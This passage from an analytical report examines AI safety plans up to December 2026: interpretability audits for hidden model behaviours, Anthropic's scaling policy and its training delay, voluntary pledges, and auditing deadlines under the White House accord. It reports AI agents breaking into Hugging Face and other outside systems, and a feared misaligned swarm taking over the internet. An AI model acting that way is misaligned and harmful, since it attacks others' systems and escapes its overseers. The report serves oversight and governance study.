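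He would still use interpretability as one safeguard among several. Suppose the audit and a set of behavioural tests each catch 60% of hidden tendencies. If their misses are independent, both fail in 16% of cases, and two clean results reduce the earlier 10% risk to 1.7%. If they miss the same cases, the second result adds nothing and the risk stays at 4.3%. So even a mediocre interpretability tool is worth having if it catches tendencies that other tests miss.

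Optimists reply that the field is young and that models are unusually easy to study. *On Optimism for Interpretability*, a 2025 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, points out that researchers can record everything that happens inside a model and repeat an experiment as often as they like, which biologists cannot do. The essay put the number of full-time interpretability researchers at under 150 worldwide. Such a small number gives some reason to hope that more researchers would speed up progress, but it is weak evidence that they would do so by 2027. Goodfire also granted that success was not guaranteed.

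In autumn 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* gave the optimists a more specific argument. In it, Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread the evidence that individual neurons respond to unrelated things, including a famous neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost none of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret in the early image model behind much of that evidence, but 99–100% were after later improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. If that holds generally, auditors could study a model's own parts and would not need an autoencoder that loses information. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis.

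Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that a language model needs only a small part of its neurons for each token (a word or piece of a word). Keeping the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the tested parts of the network raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, but those figures came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in error in 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number grew about twentyfold. An auditor of a frontier model would therefore have far more neurons to examine for each token. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds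 that nobody outside the leading developers knows how well the results carry over to those developers' unpublished architectures.

Work from Anthropic's fellowship programme supports part of Cammarata's case. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output, not only at what makes it fire. One neuron they describe fires for two things that look unrelated, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name John in both cases. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

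An audit requires more than knowing what a model's parts do, as Amodei acknowledged in 2025 when he asked what use a complete list of concepts and circuits would be. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses neurons for safety tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had added to a model by further training. The auditing method compares each neuron with its counterpart in the original model, so it suits flaws that enter late in training but would miss those already present in the original.

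The autumn results weaken one of Nanda's reasons for pessimism, that each neuron mixes several concepts. They do not yet weaken the main one, because a method can describe nearly every neuron correctly and still miss a deceptive plan that depends on thousands of them acting together.

### What would count as success

Another of Anthropic's goals was easier to test. In February 2026 the company undertook to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays people who find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed the goal on 6 October, 87 days early, after comparing the two sets of findings. So a company can deliver a research result on time, even when it had expressed only moderate confidence that it would. But the jailbreak goal had a clear technical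 path and outside findings to compare the results with, while the interpretability goal came with no comparable test.

A fair test could extend the auditing game. Researchers would prepare many models, some with planted flaws of different kinds and some with none. Auditors who did not know which models had flaws would examine each one within the usual time between releases. A second group would do the same without access to the internals. Anthropic could reasonably claim success if the first group found well over half of the flaws with few false alarms, and did clearly better than the second group. Because planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, the company could also record every serious problem that emerges after a release and whether the audit had flagged it.

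Someone other than the developer should do the scoring, perhaps the outside auditors promised under the White House accord. Amodei has admitted the weakness of self-assessment, writing of Anthropic's long public reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

### The five questions

1. **What did the plan need?** A way of examining a model's internals that reliably finds most of its problems, including ones nobody has thought of, soon enough to affect its release.
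2. **Who had to act?** Anthropic's interpretability researchers had to make the discoveries, and its leadership had to allow time for the audits.
3. **By when?** Before 1 January 2027 on the strict reading of the goal, or before the end of 2027 on the looser one.
4. **What arrived?** By 6 December 2026 Anthropic was using interpretability in its release assessments and incident investigations, mostly to explain or check for problems that people already had in mind. It had not shown that the tools find most problems. On the strict reading this is weakened delivery, with 26 days left. On the looser reading the goal is still open.
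5. **What took its place?** Anthropic relied on behavioural tests, its experience with earlier models and reviews of its training methods, with interpretability as one source of evidence among several.

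## Anthropic's promise to pause

If a developer's safeguards are late, it can still avoid much of the danger by waiting for them. On 19 September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which implied that it would wait. It removed that promise on 24 February 2026, before its models had reached the levels at which waiting would have required the greatest sacrifice. Nine months later, it announced that it was delaying training its next model anyway.

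### If-then commitments and their exception

The policy relied on if-then commitments, which are promises to apply a stated safeguard, or to stop, once a model reaches a stated capability. For example, if a model could help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Each set of protections corresponded to an AI Safety Level, or ASL (Anthropic, 2026). ASL-3 was stricter than ASL-2 and applied to more capable models.

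Anthropic presented the policy as a public promise not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had measures that kept the risk acceptable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund take this to imply that Anthropic would pause development and deployment of a model if it was about to reach the next level and the safeguards were not ready.

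The promise had an exception from the start. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and Anthropic's AI could help to prevent it. The second version, in October 2024, made the exception much easier to invoke. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case it would also press the US government to regulate. Such a situation could be normal in a race between several companies, whereas the emergency described in 2023 might never occur.

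### The fourth level

Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it could not yet specify safeguards for models several generations away. It committed to defining each level's evaluations, the tests that show whether a model needs that level's safeguards, by the time it developed models at the level below. The ASL-4 evaluations were therefore due by the time Anthropic had a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards.

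Anthropic dropped this commitment on 31 March 2025, no more than two months before it activated ASL-3. Its reason, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), was that dangerous capabilities do not naturally come in discrete levels, so defining a whole level at once would add needless complexity. The March 2025 update did describe two capabilities that would call for more than ASL-3: substantial help to a state's weapons programme and a dramatic acceleration of AI research. But according to Williams and Freund, Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards.

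In 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had "hoped" to develop the higher levels in more detail later. That may fairly describe the safeguards, but Anthropic's own changelog calls the timetable for the evaluations a commitment. That commitment was one of the least demanding in the policy, since it only required staff to write down some tests, and Anthropic withdrew it shortly before it was due.

### The safeguards that arrived

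The promise about ASL-3 worked much better. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, although it was unsure whether any model had passed the threshold. They included classifiers, AI systems that scan users' requests and the model's replies and block dangerous content. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop these, and it found that it could introduce ASL-3 without help from others and at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one, and Williams and Freund counted eleven companies that had followed Anthropic by early 2026.

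On 14 May 2025 Anthropic weakened its ASL-3 security standard by dropping the requirement to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The standard had previously made an explicit exception only for the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the main danger from biological weapons came from many users getting round a model's safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic made the standard easier to meet shortly before meeting it.

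Anthropic had done something similar the year before. Anthropic's (2026) history of the policy lists four ways the company fell short in the first year, including a round of evaluations that finished three days late. The second version of the policy extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic said the shorter interval had made its teams test often instead of thoroughly. A three-day delay is trivial, and the longer interval may well have produced better tests. But a tally of kept promises would not show the change, because the company would be on time under the new rule.

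### Three reasons for dropping the pause

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change when it released version 3.0. One was that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Anthropic had expected that a model crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish.

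AI research posed the same problem. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of one of its entry-level researchers, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like. If a model had crossed that threshold, the company would have had to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. Fourteen days later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it was not hiding the issue. But the episode illustrates Williams and Freund's criticism of the old policy, that a company has a reason not to declare a threshold crossed if doing so leads to expensive measures or a pause.

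In 2025 Anthropic dealt with this ambiguity by applying the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, so ambiguity alone does not explain why it later gave up the pause. Those safeguards were feasible, but another of Anthropic's reasons was that the ones required at higher levels might be impossible for a single company. RAND, an American research institute, has defined a series of security levels for model weights. It describes the fifth, which should withstand top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. A promise to pause until such protection exists could therefore mean pausing indefinitely.

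Anthropic's remaining reason was that governments had been slow to act. It had known in 2023 that it might be unable to meet the later levels alone, and had hoped that by the time it reached them the world would see the danger and governments would help to coordinate the safeguards. Other people's safety plans therefore relied on a policy that itself required an intervention, which did not come. Anthropic's promise was like a promise to build one part of the Oakland jobs programme on the assumption that the other parties would eventually sign.

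### What version 3.0 kept

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still commits to maintaining its ASL-3 protections. Stronger security is only a recommendation for the industry, at roughly RAND's fourth level, which would protect model weights from theft by states. Anthropic says it is concerned that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace. It conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

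The policy still requires Anthropic to delay development in two cases. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could dramatically accelerate the work of a large, top-tier research team. Anthropic must delay if it clearly leads everyone else and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay if all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are worse. Neither case applies when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is when a unilateral pause would set Anthropic back the most and perhaps be least useful.

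Anthropic partly replaced its promise to pause with two new kinds of document. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models and explain why the company is going ahead. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments".

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted it. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause when necessary, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would encourage it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer other measures. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. Still, they worried that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models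 with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would weaken their own policies without offering anything in return. They also thought Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. Such a promise would have been similar to a yearly minimum of chip time, which OpenAI's Superalignment pledge lacked.

Williams and Freund report two versions of the complaint that Anthropic broke its promise. Some people argue that the commitment to pause was stronger than Anthropic now suggests. Others say that it was always weak and that Anthropic let people think it was binding. Anthropic can reply that it always called the policy a living document and that it changed the text openly before any pause fell due. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of breaking its word, but it is little help to anyone whose plan depended on the pause, because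 a promise offers little protection if the company can withdraw it when keeping it becomes difficult.

### Later versions and the first grades

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026. Version 3.1 clarified that the company may pause whenever it thinks fit, even if the policy does not require it. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, request external reviews of Risk Reports. Version 3.4 reduced internal scrutiny. Anthropic must now share the full reports with at least 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance could read them. Anthropic said some of the information was too sensitive to circulate more widely as the company grew.

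The threshold for automated AI research changed repeatedly. Part of the current definition is a doubling of the rate of AI progress for reasons that probably include automation. Because progress compounds, doubling the rate squares a year's gain. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain. In July Anthropic added that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other factors offset this, keeping the overall rate of progress level. It acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

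Anthropic has also begun to grade itself on the Roadmap. In April 2026 it reported that it had launched its "moonshot" research projects on security and completed an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. The jailbreak-finding goal it completed in October was harder than these. The company has met several non-binding goals within months, while withdrawing others that sounded binding. The goals it met were easier, though, since launching a research project on security is much less demanding than securing a model against a state.

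### The slowdown of autumn 2026

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. He was also alarmed by the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

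Amodei thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He believed the time would now be useful, and that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators access like an employee's, that democratic countries coordinate on standards and speed, and that governments then seek global coordination. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and had begun working with such evaluators by the end of November.

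*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlined a possible federal law and described what Anthropic was already doing. The company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security than it had at the time, and "therefore delayed" the training, according to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic would postpone training further if necessary.

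Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. The announcement came eleven days after the company's stock market debut, which raised a record $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic therefore delayed its releases soon after gaining public shareholders, who might be expected to dislike a delay.

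Amodei proposed a legal waiting period before a developer may use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. The period would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it this way.

Anthropic decides which models the experiment covers and when training has ended. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, by the pseudonymous annawang (2026), proposes a wait that would be easier to check. A developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, with an auditor, and could then use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. This restriction would also be broader than Anthropic's, which covers only research aimed at improving capabilities.

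### How much time the delays gain

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a mathematical model of how AI research speeds up as AI systems take it over. All the estimates in the table come from this model. Lifland (2026) gives the project's own medians in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the model separately for superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Their agreement therefore doesn't independently confirm the model.

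| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
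| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

Delaying the pretraining run has so little effect because the delay happens only once and research continues in the meantime. Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods with the models they already have, and the run that starts in January can use those improvements. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect. The estimate also leaves out Anthropic's other steps. According to a reader's comment under StanislavKrym's post, these include moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

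A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again to each new model. Each wait delays research by less than its full length, since researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose, using invented figures, that each model makes research *k* times as fast as the one before. During a wait of *w* days, the company does only *w*/*k* days' worth of research at the new speed, so it loses *w*(1 − 1/*k*) days. If *k* is 1.5, a 14-day wait delays research by 4.7 days and a 60-day wait by 20. Over six generations the delays add up to 28 and 120 days, which is longer than a single wait but much shorter than the six waits combined.

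In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) also assumes six more generations, which he considers optimistic, and finds the 14-day offer so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks 85 would have been fairer than 50. Lifland is kinder about the experiment, calling its effect "non-negligible" and seeing value in practising the technique, but he believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

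The measures fall short even by Amodei's standard. He wanted an extra year or two, but a 60-day wait gains about four months. At the same ratio of delay to wait, gaining one year would take a wait of about 174 days. Anthropic's 14-day wait gains little more than a month, and only if the company continues the experiment through all the models that follow.

The stated purpose of the pretraining delay was to improve the security of the weights and the alignment of the model before training began. If six weeks of work makes the model much harder to steal or less likely to misbehave, the delay is worthwhile even though it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

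### A slowdown without a promise

In November Anthropic decided that its safeguards were not good enough for its next model and held back training until they improved, roughly as its 2023 policy had implied it would. By then it had no obligation to do so. According to Amodei, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the policy's provision for a developer with a clear lead probably did not apply.

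This weakens the argument from the record in one respect. Someone who judged Anthropic only by whether it kept its promises would have trusted it less after February and thought it unlikely to slow down by the end of the year. Williams and Freund expected no pause even under the old promise. But a company's leaders can change their minds when the danger looks greater, and Amodei seems to have done so because of new evidence between February and November, including the break-in and the acceleration of research. A forecast based on how companies behaved when models were weaker may therefore be too pessimistic.

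But the slowdown supports the argument about timing and strength. A plan that relies on the promise needs Anthropic to stop for as long as its safeguards require, and so far Anthropic has delayed by six weeks. Amodei calls this "very substantial" in a race between close competitors, and he has a point, since six weeks would use up almost half of a three-month lead over the nearest rival. But the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A company that must give up so much of its lead to postpone those capabilities so briefly is unlikely to volunteer for a year's delay.

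Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges Anthropic's wider record similarly mixed, saying the company sometimes accepts near-term setbacks to do the right thing and sometimes does not. This suggests that a short voluntary delay at Anthropic is quite likely when its leaders are worried, but that a long one is unlikely unless its competitors have to slow down too. The wording of its current policy changes neither estimate much.

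### The five questions

1. **What did the plan need?** A developer that would stop training or deploying models whenever its safeguards were not ready for them.
2. **Who had to act?** Anthropic's leadership and, for the higher levels, governments and the other frontier developers as well.
3. **By when?** Before a model passed each capability threshold. The tests for ASL-4 were due by the time Anthropic developed a model that needed ASL-3.
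4. **What arrived?** Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, with a slightly narrowed security standard. It dropped the deadline for the ASL-4 tests in March 2025 and the implied pause in February 2026. The training delay that it announced in November is weakened delivery of the original promise, and on 6 December 2026 it still has weeks to run.
5. **What took its place?** Risk Reports, a Roadmap of non-binding goals, a duty to delay in two narrow cases, and an experimental 14-day wait before new models help with capabilities research.

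## Voluntary pledges to governments, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause by rewriting its own policy. A promise to a government should be harder to drop, because the government can respond with a law. Leading AI companies have made three main rounds of such promises: to the White House in July 2023, at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, and to the White House again in September 2026. Breaking them carries no set penalty, so their value depends largely on whether outsiders can tell when a company has broken one.

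### Eight commitments in 2023

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the first White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to have staff and outsiders test their models for dangerous behaviour, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights and to reward people who reported vulnerabilities. The other four commitments were to label AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

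The July text covered only models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4, so it would never have applied to a company that stayed behind the leaders. The September text covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. The White House did not arrange for anyone to monitor the results in either round.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did some of that monitoring in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken from a phrase in the original text and worth one point or none. The indicators for the commitment on model weights, for example, are cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. A company earned a point only if its own published documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the phrase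 described. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6% of them. The whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple came last with 4 points (13.3%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies.

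The sixteen companies scored lowest on securing model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero, and none earned all three points. Only Anthropic gave evidence of a programme to detect insider threats. A safety plan that relies on a developer's safeguards depends heavily on this commitment, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without those safeguards.

The 53% average reflects what the companies disclosed publicly, so it is not the share of promises they kept. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. A company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would score zero, and some secrecy about security is sensible. Other features of the scoring favour the companies. Fourteen of them got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many because they made no models that produce either. Without that commitment, the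 average falls to about 47%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did other things that undermined it.

A point also does not show that the pledge changed what a company did. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which they already had commercial reasons to do. OpenAI's high score covers a period in which it dissolved its Superalignment team, and one of the five points it missed was for empowering its trust and safety teams.

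### Safety frameworks by the Paris summit

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. They made a promise that was much easier to check, which was to each publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Each framework had to state the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and how the company would keep its models below them. If a company could not keep a model below the thresholds, it promised not to develop or deploy that model. The Seoul pledge therefore extended the if-then commitments in Anthropic's policy to companies in several parts of the world.

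Nine of the sixteen published a framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the South Korean internet company Naver had theirs by the end of 2024. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft published in the last weeks before the summit. Elon Musk's xAI published only a draft, and the other six had produced nothing comparable. By Williams and Freund's count, twelve companies, including Anthropic, had such policies by early 2026, which suggests that few of the signatories that missed the deadline published one in the following year.

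The burst of publications before the Paris summit is good evidence that a pledge can change what companies do. Five companies that had no published framework before 2025 all released one within weeks of the deadline, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The companies had a fixed date and a specific document to produce, much like the students in Buehler's experiments who had a deadline set by someone else.

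But the deadline applied only to publishing a framework. Each company chose its own thresholds and could change them later, as Anthropic did in February 2026. No outside body was responsible for judging whether a framework was strict enough or whether the company was following it. The number of published frameworks is therefore weak evidence that companies will keep the hardest promise they made in Seoul, which was to give up a model they cannot make safe.

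### The accord of September 2026

President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The signing followed a summer in which several developers' models had broken into outside computer systems. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed pledges in both 2023 and 2024, did not sign this one.

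Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
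- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

This structure demands more than the 2023 commitments, which assigned no one to check whether companies kept their promises. An outside auditor has less reason than an internal team to avoid criticising the company, and a board committee can press executives who ignore a finding. The structure works only if the auditor is competent and independent and the committee is willing to act.

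Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, pointed out that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps in some form or had committed to them before. External testing, for instance, was part of the first commitment in 2023.

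Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the signatories promised outside audits without defining who is qualified to do them, what makes an auditor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An auditor might have helped design the controls under review, or might agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would probably gain business from stricter rules, but the gaps are real. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, similarly objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

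The accord is at least public. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that another voluntary framework, which came out of a White House meeting that August, is not public. People outside the arrangement therefore cannot check whether a company is following the framework.

### The deadlines of 31 December and 31 January

The accord originally had no dates. A White House task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, adopted its charter on 15 October. That started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI's rapid development (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December the task force met the six signatories, and they agreed on five commitments with deadlines (listed in Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The last column of the table lists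 suggested evidence that would let an outsider check each commitment.

| Deadline | What each company is to do | Evidence that it has done so |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The company names the team's head and describes the team's powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The company names the auditor and states the scope of the work |
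| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The company publishes a plan with dates |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | The company publishes the standards, or the auditor confirms them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for a committee of independent board members to meet and check compliance | The company confirms that the committee met and says who sits on it |

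As of 6 December 2026, the first deadline is 25 days away. Six companies made five commitments each, so full delivery means meeting thirty commitments on time. Hiring an auditor in February would count as late delivery, and naming a team with no authority would count as weakened delivery. The task force's 120 days end on 12 February, so its members will be able to see which companies met the deadlines before that period ends.

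Only one of the five commitments, the roadmap, is inherently public. If a company is silent about the other four on 1 January, outsiders will not know whether it missed a deadline or met it without announcing it. Wang and colleagues faced the same difficulty with the 2023 commitments. They recommended that future pledges specify what evidence is enough to show completion and require companies to disclose it, for instance in a transparency report after six months. The December commitments include dates but do not require this disclosure.

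The wording also makes some of the pledges easy to meet. According to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to hire auditors but only "will aim" to have the board committees meet. A company whose committee does not meet by 31 January could say that it tried. The audit promise is firmer, but a company can keep it by signing a contract on 31 December, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. At the recent pace, a developer could release several models between hiring its auditor and receiving the first report.

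Some of the hiring may also have happened already. By the end of November, OpenAI had named its outside assessors and Anthropic had begun working with independent evaluators. If either company counts these arrangements, it will meet the deadline without doing more. The resulting audit could still be valuable, but it would be weak evidence that the accord changed the company's behavior.

A safety plan would therefore need more than thirty ticks in a table to succeed. Auditors would need enough access to find serious problems, including in models that only the company's staff can use, and would have to report them without the company approving the wording. A published case in which an auditor found a dangerous fault and the company delayed or restricted the model until it had fixed the fault would be a clear sign of success. Such a case can exist by 31 December only if an auditor was at work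 before the deadline, so even if the accord met all its dates, it could be unclear for months whether the plan had succeeded.

### Do pledges lead to laws?

Defenders of voluntary pledges can argue that, even if some companies break them, pledges spread a practice while legislators are still debating, and a law can later make the practice compulsory. The 2023 signatories intended to follow their commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The 2026 accord likewise says that it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Wang and colleagues accept that voluntary commitments let companies try different ways of meeting them and let countries with different legal systems converge on similar practices.

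Safety frameworks are the best example. Anthropic published the first in 2023, sixteen companies each promised one in Seoul, and in 2025 California passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish theirs. This order fits the defence but does not prove that the Seoul pledge led to the law. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted frameworks without the pledge, and a legislator could have copied theirs directly. The pledge more plausibly influenced the companies that published just before the Paris summit. It may also have left fewer companies with a reason to fight the law, by making frameworks normal among large developers.

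Critics can reply that a pledge also gives a government an excuse not to legislate, and the recent American record partly supports them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as formalising self-regulation as Washington's response to a series of safety failures. On the day he signed it, Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and promised that the government would not support calls for guardrails. Duball calls the accord a stopgap in place of federal legislation, which Trump opposes and on which Congress is deadlocked. But if Trump would have opposed a law anyway, the accord may not have prevented one. In that case it should be compared with no federal action at all, and it looks better by that comparison.

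The defence is therefore convincing for cheap, public practices, such as writing a framework, but weaker for expensive measures that outsiders cannot see. Seventeen months after the first companies promised to secure their model weights, most signatories had published no evidence of doing so. A law does not remove this difficulty, because somebody still has to check whether companies obey it. A year after California passed its law, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how the state implements it will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

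### The five questions

1. **What did the plan need?** Developers that would test, secure and, if necessary, hold back their models before any law made them, with enough published evidence for outsiders to check.
2. **Who had to act?** Sixteen companies under the 2023 commitments, sixteen under the Seoul commitments and six under the 2026 accord.
3. **By when?** The 2023 commitments applied immediately. The Seoul frameworks were due by the Paris summit in February 2025, and the accord's first measures are due by 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027.
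4. **What arrived?** Companies had published evidence for 53% of the 2023 indicators on average, and for 17% on the security of model weights. Nine of the sixteen Seoul signatories published a framework on time and one published a draft. The accord's deadlines are still open.
5. **What took its place?** Where a pledge fell short, outsiders had to rely on each company's own judgement, and governments mostly responded by asking for new pledges. California made safety frameworks compulsory for the largest developers.

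## The EU AI Act and the search for a US federal law

A voluntary pledge covers only the companies that make it, and keeping it can put them at a disadvantage. Suppose two equally advanced developers would both rather spend two more months testing their models than release them now. If only one waits, it loses customers and may fall behind, so each may release early. A law can make both wait, which is why many safety plans need one. The law has to be in force before the models it is meant to control exist.

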